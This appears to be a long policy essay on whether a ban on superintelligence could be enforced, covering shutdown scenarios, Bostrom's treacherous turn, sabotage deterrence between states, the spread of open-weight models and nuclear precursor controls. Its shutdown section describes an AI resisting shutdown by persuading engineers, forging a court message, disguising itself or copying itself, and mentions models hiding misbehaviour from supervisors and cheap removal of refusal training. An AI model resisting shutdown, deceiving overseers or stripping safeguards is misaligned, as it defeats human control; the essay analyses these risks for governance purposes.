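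SB 27 would mostly slow development down. A company that spent a smaller share of its compute on self-improvement and waited before using each new model could still reach superintelligence, but it would take longer. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could also allow speed limits and absolute limits on how capable models become. An absolute limit could halt development before superintelligence, but officials would have to choose a measure of capability that still worked for models more advanced than any they had tested.

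## Whether a ban could be enforced once a superintelligence exists

If governments adopted no earlier limits, or those limits failed, officials would have to enforce the ban against a superintelligence that already existed. Whether they succeeded would depend on how it reacted to an order to stop, how many copies of it there were, and whether its owner cooperated.

### Four situations the authorities might face

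A ban would be easiest to enforce against a superintelligence that ran in one data centre and did not resist shutdown. An inspector would arrive with a court order, the company's engineers would stop the program, and police would take the storage drives. The company might appeal or hide a backup, but courts and police routinely deal with uncooperative companies.

Enforcing the ban would still require the system to accept shutdown orders from the authorities. A developer that built an obedient superintelligence would probably make it obey the developer, so an inspector's order might have no effect until the company passed it on.

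A system could resist a court's shutdown order without force. It could persuade the engineers that the order was a mistake, forge a message from the court withdrawing it, or disguise itself as another program in the same building. The threat of prison, which makes people obey court orders, wouldn't deter it.

If copies of a superintelligence exist elsewhere, the authorities have to find all of them, even if every copy would accept shutdown. If there are 20 copies and the authorities have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they have about a 36% chance of finding them all. Some copies may be in countries without such a ban. If the system resists shutdown, a copy the authorities miss could help restore the ones they delete.

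Finally, the owner may refuse to comply and use the system to resist enforcement. This could happen even if the AI does exactly what its owner asks. It could find security flaws in the police's computers, warn of a raid, and write excellent legal arguments for delay. It might also make its owner so rich, or so useful to the government, that ministers lose interest in enforcing the ban. Research that made AI perfectly obedient would stop a system from resisting its owner, but it would make a defiant owner more powerful.

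The owner could also be a government. In September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A leader who believes that has a strong reason to protect a superintelligence project at home, and the police are unlikely to overrule the head of state.

### The treacherous turn and decisive strategic advantage

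Officials might not know in advance whether a system would resist. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described what he called a treacherous turn. An AI whose goals conflict with its makers' may realise that they would change it or switch it off if they knew. Behaving well is then its best plan, but only until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it.

The argument assumes that the AI has such goals, plans far ahead and can hide its intentions from people who are looking for them. One objection is that less capable systems would probably try too early and get caught, which would warn everyone. People have already caught models trying to hide misbehaviour from their supervisors, as in the attack on Hugging Face reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That supports the objection, as long as developers respond well to the warning. If they only train models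 until they stop seeing bad behaviour, they may remove just the attempts that are easy to catch.

Bostrom also introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The holder could be an AI acting for itself, or a company or state that controls one. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that either the United States or China would get that far ahead, because the two are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the first country to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one. That country would still need time to turn its research into weapons or factories.

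However, defying a ban takes much less power than dominating the world. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions, though few people think it could conquer its neighbours. An owner who could make a raid too dangerous, or threaten serious damage in return, might keep a superintelligence even if several rivals had similar systems.

### What the 2021 proof rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, gave a mathematical argument that no method of control could be perfect. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

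Suppose somebody had a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always determined correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step, and so causes harm, only if T finishes. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since this works for every T and I, Harm could determine whether any program finishes on any input. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

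To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, would take in data as complex as the state of the world, and could perform at least one harmful action. They conclude that nobody can write a control program that blocks the machine whenever it would do harm and allows it to run otherwise.

The mathematics is sound, but it gives little reason to expect enforcement to fail in practice. A laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, yet people use laptops without a perfect test for harmful software. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about smartphones, though they doubt that people could be as relaxed about superintelligence. They also accept that an approximate test might be possible, with an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

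*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains that the main gap in the proof is that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers can write a program to be easier to check, and they could in principle design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs inside itself.

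The proof also allows a cautious test that approves only programs it can show to be harmless, although this test would reject some harmless programs too. It would be useful only if capable systems could pass it. Alfonseca and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because existing methods for proving that software is correct work only on very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. CSER agrees that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees.

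Designs that people can check would help a government that licensed AI projects before training, but they would help much less after somebody had broken the law. The offender would have chosen the design, and a company secretly racing to build a superintelligence would have little reason to slow down to make it easy to inspect.

Officials who only wanted to switch off a superintelligence would need to know that it was one, but not whether it would do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general procedure can decide either question. But an imperfect test could still identify the particular system officials were dealing with.

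### Why a superintelligence might still be stoppable

A superintelligence would still be a program that needed chips and electricity. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them could draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is about as much as 58,000 American homes. An electricity company can cut off a data centre without understanding the programs inside. Backup generators would keep it running for a while, but they need fuel. If the system depended on one very large data centre, soldiers could surround the building and block fuel deliveries until the generators ran out.

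Cutting the power would work best against a system that hadn't had time to prepare. A system that expected a power cut might copy itself elsewhere or find a way to run on fewer chips. A superintelligence that went unnoticed by the government for as long as the Medicare break-in did would have had about three months to make itself harder to switch off.

Defenders could also use AI to watch for intrusions, repair security flaws and search for hidden copies. Thousands of slightly weaker systems might together match one superintelligence, especially if they controlled most of the world's chips. But a ban would limit the defenders to weaker systems unless the government exempted itself. The defenders would also have to trust their own AI not to help the system they were trying to stop.

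The first superintelligence might be weak in the physical world, too. The usual definition covers only cognitive tasks, and a machine that could design a better factory would still need people to build it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes robots as rudimentary, though they have improved since then. But a superintelligence could hire people or trick them into helping, and a willing owner could provide staff, buildings and guards from the start.

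The authorities might well defeat a superintelligence that resisted them if they found it early, it was confined to one place, and it had no powerful owner. They would have less reason for confidence if the owner were a major company, and very little if the owner were a nuclear-armed state.

### Destroying a superintelligence under S. 5493

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also ban precursors, so the ban would apply before a superintelligence exists. Roll Call reported that companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing a system, and get its final approval before public deployment. If these measures failed, the department would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", according to Sanders and Casar's summary.

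The summary doesn't explain how. The word "supervise" suggests that someone else, most likely the owner's engineers, would destroy the system. This would require the department to know that the system exists and where every copy is, the owner to cooperate, the system not to prevent its destruction, and inspectors to be able to confirm that nothing is left. The provision therefore assumes the situation most like ordinary law enforcement.

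One half of the bill's definition includes AI that only matches human performance, which engineers could probably delete like any other software. Fewer of the covered systems would be this easy to delete if the bill covers only a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", as Cappelletti (2026) described it in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The other half of the definition covers AI that could overthrow the American government, and such an AI might also be able to stop the government department responsible for destroying it.

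The provision could still save time, because officials who already had the power to order destruction wouldn't have to ask Congress for it during an emergency. They could also prepare for owners who refused, for example by keeping a list of large data centres, arranging for electricity companies to cut the power, and practising with their own technicians.

None of this would reach a superintelligence in another country. To deal with one abroad, the summary relies on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. These might prevent a foreign project from succeeding, but they offer no way to destroy a system that already exists.

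### Sabotage between states

A government that can't send police into a rival country's data centre can still attack it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, developed this idea with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

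Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's project before it produces a superintelligence. A state might begin by spying, then secretly interfere with a model's training. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the site or threaten other targets. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Data centres are vulnerable because their size and heat make them difficult to put underground.

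Russia would have reason to act even if a superintelligence obeyed its American owners perfectly because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, it would hardly trust an American promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes. It also wouldn't need to wait for AI that was better than humans at everything. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the feared system as one that exceeds humans in all strategically important areas.

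Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM depends on stopping a rival's project before it succeeds. A state therefore has to recognise the project in time, and most of the criticism concerns whether it could. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two of them are that a rival can't build a superintelligence without crossing a particular line, and that outsiders can see when the rival has crossed it.

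Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. It might also be hard to tell whether a country has crossed the line. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, couldn't precisely measure the acceleration in AI research, and a foreign spy would probably have worse information.

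Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it needs the rival's permission to check whether the line has been crossed. The state could threaten other targets to force the rival to admit inspectors, but that would be much more dangerous.

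Spies may also watch the wrong things. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points to DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 and owed much of its success to better algorithms. Spies who count chips could miss a similar advance. They could also see a country buying chips for ordinary cloud computing and think it was racing to build superintelligence.

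Fear of missing the real thing could make such mistakes common. Let p be the chance that a rival is about to succeed, L the loss if it does, and A the cost of attacking. If an attack would certainly work, a government that compares only these costs will attack when

p × L > A.

If a country's leaders think losing the race would be 100 times as bad as an attack, they will attack whenever they put the chance that a rival's project is about to succeed above 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 attacks would hit projects that weren't about to succeed. The rival can do the same calculation, so it may decide to attack first.

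Sabotage may not stop a determined country either. MIRI's essay notes that developers can restart from a saved copy of a model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In exercises where players took the roles of the United States and China, Abecassis found that sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. For example, if a project needed six months of work and an attack destroyed one month's progress every two months, it would still finish in ten months.

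Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. A state that ignores the threat may lose its AI project to sabotage, but it would lose the same project by obeying, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be worthwhile. A country that expects attacks has to spend money protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research, and it may choose a slower and less alarming method. They also think many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They argue that most forecasts put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, so rivals would have time to act. That could be enough time for a state with its hackers already in position, since it wouldn't have to pass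 a law or win a court case first.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival seems eager to test them. This is a good reply as far as the deterred country is concerned, since it may stay further from a line it can't locate. But the country making the threat still has to find out what its rival is doing before deciding whether to attack.

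The two sides partly agree on the need for an earlier line. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as too vague a line, and accept that automated research might be too close to superintelligence to serve as one. In that case, they would use inspections to enforce earlier limits. Abecassis would start with the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that a world where threats of sabotage restrain AI development would still carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI work and to prepare for an international agreement to use those means.

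## How the spread of near-threshold models weakens later bans

A government can enforce a halt much more easily while only a few companies have models close to the forbidden level. If it waits, more people will have such models, and building a new one will take less computing power.

### Why a model is harder to control than a factory

When a government closes a chemical plant, the owner has to find another site, buy equipment and hire staff to resume production. To resume using a model, its owner only needs a copy of the weights. Sending the one terabyte of weights in a leading open model takes a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection, which many homes have. Both sender and recipient then have the full product of a training run costing perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars.

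Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban customers or strengthen safeguards.

People can also change a copy. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of it from Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, using one GPU. AISI's testers got DeepSeek's V4-Pro to do some hacking tasks it had refused without changing the model, by asking again a few times.

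Further training can add abilities too. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 turning the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, which could only continue a piece of text, into a chatbot that followed instructions. A model that is legal when it's released may therefore later cross a capability threshold, and officials can't retest versions they don't know about.

### How models and methods get out

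Many developers publish their models' weights deliberately, while others lose control of them. Meta intended the original LLaMA only for approved researchers, but about a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download.

Unauthorised access does less lasting harm if nobody takes the weights. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it because nobody had taken the weights.

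Techniques for building better AI are even harder to keep secret than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways an outsider might obtain them from a company, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The outsider would still have to train a model, but could do it with less compute.

A rival can also distil a model by training its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing this. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reported that the agencies considered distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

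That may exaggerate what distillation can do. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of another model's answers would be less than a thousandth of that. Distillation probably helps most in post-training, where a small number of good examples can make a large difference, and the imitator still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more careful claim. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

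### How well companies protect their weights

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the scale that most people now use to discuss the theft of model weights. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
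| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic disputed the findings because RAND had assessed the company without access to its internal systems.

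That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic's own account isn't much more reassuring. In its August risk report, the company said its safeguards didn't cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using chains of previously unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, was secure against such attackers. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that experts want more investment in security and more government oversight.

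This means that if the American government ordered a company to delete a frontier model, it couldn't be confident that the company had the only copy. None of this shows that a foreign government has stolen one.

Better security could fix much of this. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level. A government could start such a programme without deciding whether to ban anything. But companies would have to finish the work before training the models they most wanted to protect, because better security can't recover a model that has already been stolen.

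### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models give anyone abilities that only a few companies had months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

To get this figure, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better on Epoch's Capabilities Index. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This standard is generous to open models, and the gap grows to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher.

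Other measurements give gaps of three to ten months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the Artificial Analysis index score of a closed model only 3.4 months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

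In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

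| Measurement | Months behind |
|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, general index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, general index | 4, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI, overall ability | 6 |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 |

The true gap between open and closed models may be wider, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. All these figures also start from a closed model's public release. If a developer held a model for six months before releasing it, as happened with GPT-4, a four-month gap would become ten months.

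Even ten months is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability today and an open model follows in six months. A government with a law already in force and the five-month response lag from the earlier example could act a month before the open model arrived. A government that still had to pass a law, with a lag of 24 months, would act 18 months after anyone could download such a model. Its order would also have to reach the open model's developer, which might well be in China.

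### What falling compute needs do to a limit

A copied model gives somebody an ability that already exists. Better algorithms let people build the same ability themselves, with fewer chips each year. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes C operations to train today will take

C × 3^(−t)

after t years. The requirement falls a hundredfold when 3^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

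The table below applies this to a 90-day training run, assuming each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The last two columns show what the limits in MIRI's draft treaty (10^24 FLOP for a training run and 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster) would have to become to stay as strict as they are today.

| Years from now | FLOP to train today's 10^26 model | H100s needed | Equally strict training limit | Equally strict cluster limit |
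|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 3.7 × 10^22 | Less than 1 |
| 4.2 | 10^24 | 320 | 10^22 | Less than 1 |

If governments adopted the 10^24 FLOP limit now and never changed it, within 4.2 years it would allow models as capable as those that take 10^26 FLOP to train today. Scher and colleagues propose letting governments revise the limit and restricting research on algorithms to slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

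A treaty that began three years from now with the same 10^24 FLOP limit would allow models that take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. To be as strict as a treaty that began now, it would have to forbid training runs above 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and monitor people who own a single H100, which costs about $30,000. After 4.2 years, the equivalent training limit would be 10^22 FLOP, below which the present draft doesn't require monitoring. *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to stop them would be onerous and fail sooner.

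Epoch's data allow a rough check on the threefold rate. GPT-4 (March 2023) was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher 21 months later with 3.3 × 10^24, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) was trained with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher that December with 4.2 × 10^24, which is a fall by a factor of nearly 15 a year.

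The second comparison probably overstates the progress in algorithms. If DeepSeek learned from the answers of American models, as the security agencies allege, some of the saving depended on compute that other companies had already used. That kind of saving would mostly stop if nobody built stronger models to imitate. But if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, and the hundredfold fall would take 2.1 years.

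Anthropic (2026) accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that the law may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. Such a threshold would keep up with better algorithms but bring back the difficulty of measuring capabilities.

### Does the spread matter if chips are scarce?

Somebody with a copy of a model still needs chips to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. Stored compactly, at four bits each, these take up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take 18 H100s, slightly more than the treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster. However, about a dozen H200s would be enough and would fall below the limit, because an H200 has the same computing power as an H100 but more memory.

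Epoch found in August 2025 that when the best AI reached a new level of performance, models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched it within a year.

Some kinds of harm require only a few chips. AISI estimated that an attempt at one of its simulated network attacks, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could afford hundreds of attempts. Running 10,000 a day at DeepSeek's price would cost only about $12,000, but work on that scale, which automated AI research would require, would still need a data centre that a government could look for. The scarcity of chips is therefore a good reason to think a late ban could still prevent superintelligence, but not that it could prevent dangerous hacking.

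### How close is a near-threshold model?

How much a copy of a near-threshold model helps someone build a superintelligence depends on what the remaining progress requires. If it requires an enormous new training run, most people with copies will get no further, and a limit on training could still stop the few who might. If it mainly requires better post-training or better software around the model, thousands of people could try, and a training limit would miss most of them. Davidson and colleagues found that cheap improvements to a finished model can help more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Nobody knows whether a handful of such improvements would be enough to reach superintelligence.

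As more groups look for the improvement that would take a near-threshold model to superintelligence, it becomes more likely that at least one will find it, even if each group will probably fail. If 1,000 groups each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

### Open models in defence and research

Open models do a lot of good. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to anyone, and the developer can't withdraw it later. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. An open letter in the summer of 2026 defended the importance of open models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

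These models can also help defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected and analysed the July attack largely with its own AI. The company used GLM-5.2 to help, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, considers that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

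Evidence from October supports Papadatos. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Faster updates would help, and the same model could presumably help write them, but attackers only need to succeed before users install the fix.

The arguments for open models mostly support keeping the ones people already have. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face even though it trailed the best closed models by months. A rule against publishing the weights of models near the threshold would still have allowed its release if officials had set the threshold well above it. Governments are barely watching for open releases near the threshold. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models cover some closed models but apparently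 no open ones so far.

### If the best models stay inside

The gap between open and closed models could widen if more companies kept their best models internal. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for programming and for generating data. Outsiders can't distil a model without being able to query it, so imitators would have to learn from older ones.

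That would help a late ban, because officials would have fewer copies to find. But it would also make thieves more interested in the internal models, and the companies' security is still too weak to stop a determined state. A wider gap also gives the public more time only if the leading company stops, because otherwise it could use the internal model to build a superintelligence, however far behind everyone else is.

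### The price of a year

At the threefold rate, a year's delay makes a given compute limit three times less strict. A government can compensate by lowering the limit, but it would then have to inspect many more people. It would have to monitor clusters of five H100s instead of 16, and universities and small firms have clusters of five, as do AI companies.

A later ban can't compensate for models that are already public. If open models stay six months behind closed ones, a ban that begins in December 2026 leaves the world with open models about as good as the best closed ones of June 2026. Delaying the ban by a year raises that level to the best closed models of June 2027. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, the best downloadable model would then handle tasks three to eight times as long as it would have under the earlier ban.

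How much a year's delay weakens a later ban depends on the year. A delay in 2020 would have weakened it very little, because the models that spread were harmless. A delay during the year when open models first become able to do most AI research could make it almost entirely ineffective. Someone who sees a 20% chance of that happening in the next 12 months should count a year's delay as a 20% chance of losing the ban's main advantage, which is that only a few companies have to obey it.

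Governments could limit the spread of these models without halting development by requiring stronger security and forbidding the release of weights for models above a certain capability. If a ban then came a year later, fewer dangerous copies would have spread in that time, but algorithms would have kept improving.

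## What chemical and nuclear controls on precursors show

Governments have spent decades controlling the precursors of nuclear and chemical weapons. Treaties forbid the finished weapons, but inspectors mostly check uranium, centrifuges and industrial chemicals, long before a weapon exists. These controls have had major successes and serious failures, and both are relevant to a ban on superintelligence.

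### The 1946 plan to control uranium mines

In January 1946, the US government asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the obvious plan of having countries outlaw atomic bombs and inspectors look for violations. They unanimously concluded that this plan offered no prospect of security.

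Their main reason was that a country can do most of the work towards a bomb as part of a civil energy programme. It needs to mine uranium and run reactors either way, so until a late stage only its intentions differ. Inspectors can't see intentions, and they would struggle to recognise a factory using a method they had never heard of. Inspection would also take a lot of people. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one large enrichment plant.

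The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report called for danger signals that would "flash early enough" for other countries to act, which is the timing condition. It therefore proposed giving an international agency a monopoly on every dangerous activity. It classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building a weapon from that. The agency would own all the uranium mines, so a mine opened by anyone else would itself be a "red light", and nobody would have to wait for evidence of what the uranium was for.

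Countries could still do safer things on their own, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contained additives that made it hard to use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues thought a country that took the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

They warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and people questioned part of that line within weeks. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Department of State, 1946), a press notice from April, announced that scientists from the wartime bomb project had met to reconsider denaturing and decided that it was useful but couldn't remove the danger by itself.

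The United States took a modified version of the plan to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected the plan and tested its bomb in 1949. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode in 2021 for lessons about AI. They found that very radical proposals for international control can win wide support, but some of that support may be shallow or cynical.

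### When does someone start to manufacture a bomb?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is much more permissive than the 1946 plan. Apart from the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, its members promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them. They accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. They may own enrichment plants, which the 1946 plan would have prohibited, if they declare the plants and let inspectors in.

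The treaty doesn't define "manufacture". William Foster, an American negotiator, told the Senate that building a prototype would count, as would making parts useful only in a bomb (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?*, 2008). Enriching or stockpiling uranium for a peaceful programme would not count if it was done under inspection. Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, thought the treaty dealt "only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted" (Washington Examiner, *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?*). On this reading, a country could lawfully get within weeks of having the material for a bomb.

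Ford (2010) argues in *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* that manufacture begins well before final assembly and depends on a country's purpose. Governments rarely write down a plan to break the treaty, so officials have to infer the purpose. A 2005 American list of signs to look for included undeclared facilities, front companies, and programmes poorly suited to producing electricity but well suited to producing weapons.

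The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also forbids "development". The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons* interprets this to include modelling a warhead on a computer. But even on that reading, enriching uranium is illegal only if the country intends to use it in a weapon.

A law against attempting to build superintelligence would face the same difficulty. A developer could say it is only making a better assistant, much as a country can say it is only making reactor fuel. A court would have to infer the developer's purpose from evidence such as its hiring, spending and internal messages.

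Officials may also avoid a conclusion that would oblige them to act. Ford quotes Bill Clinton as saying in 1998 that automatic sanctions put great pressure on a government to "fudge an evaluation of the facts". American intelligence had learned that containers for Chinese missiles had reached Pakistan, but the government decided it couldn't prove that there were missiles inside. Ford worked for the next, Republican administration and isn't neutral about Clinton, but he is quoting Clinton's own admission. A law that automatically closed an AI company when it reached some threshold would tempt officials to decide that the company was just below it.

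### How much material matters, and how soon

If countries are allowed to have enrichment plants, inspectors need to know how much missing material is serious and how quickly they must detect the loss. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

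The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. This is sensible for an alarm, because a country planning to cheat would prepare first. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a developer has the software and staff ready to exploit a new model immediately.

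*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time inspectors take to detect a theft should roughly match the time needed to make a weapon's parts. The IAEA's goals are not always that strict. It usually aims to detect a loss of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. A country that removed metal the day after an inspection could have the parts ready about three weeks before the inspectors returned and could detect the loss, and deciding how to respond would take more time.

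### Why a limit at 90% would come too late

Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, while natural uranium is only 0.7%. A country that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, even though 20% is less than a quarter of 90%.

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. To enrich the uranium to 20% uranium-235, a country has to remove about 965 of the other atoms, leaving seven in 35. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 27 more.

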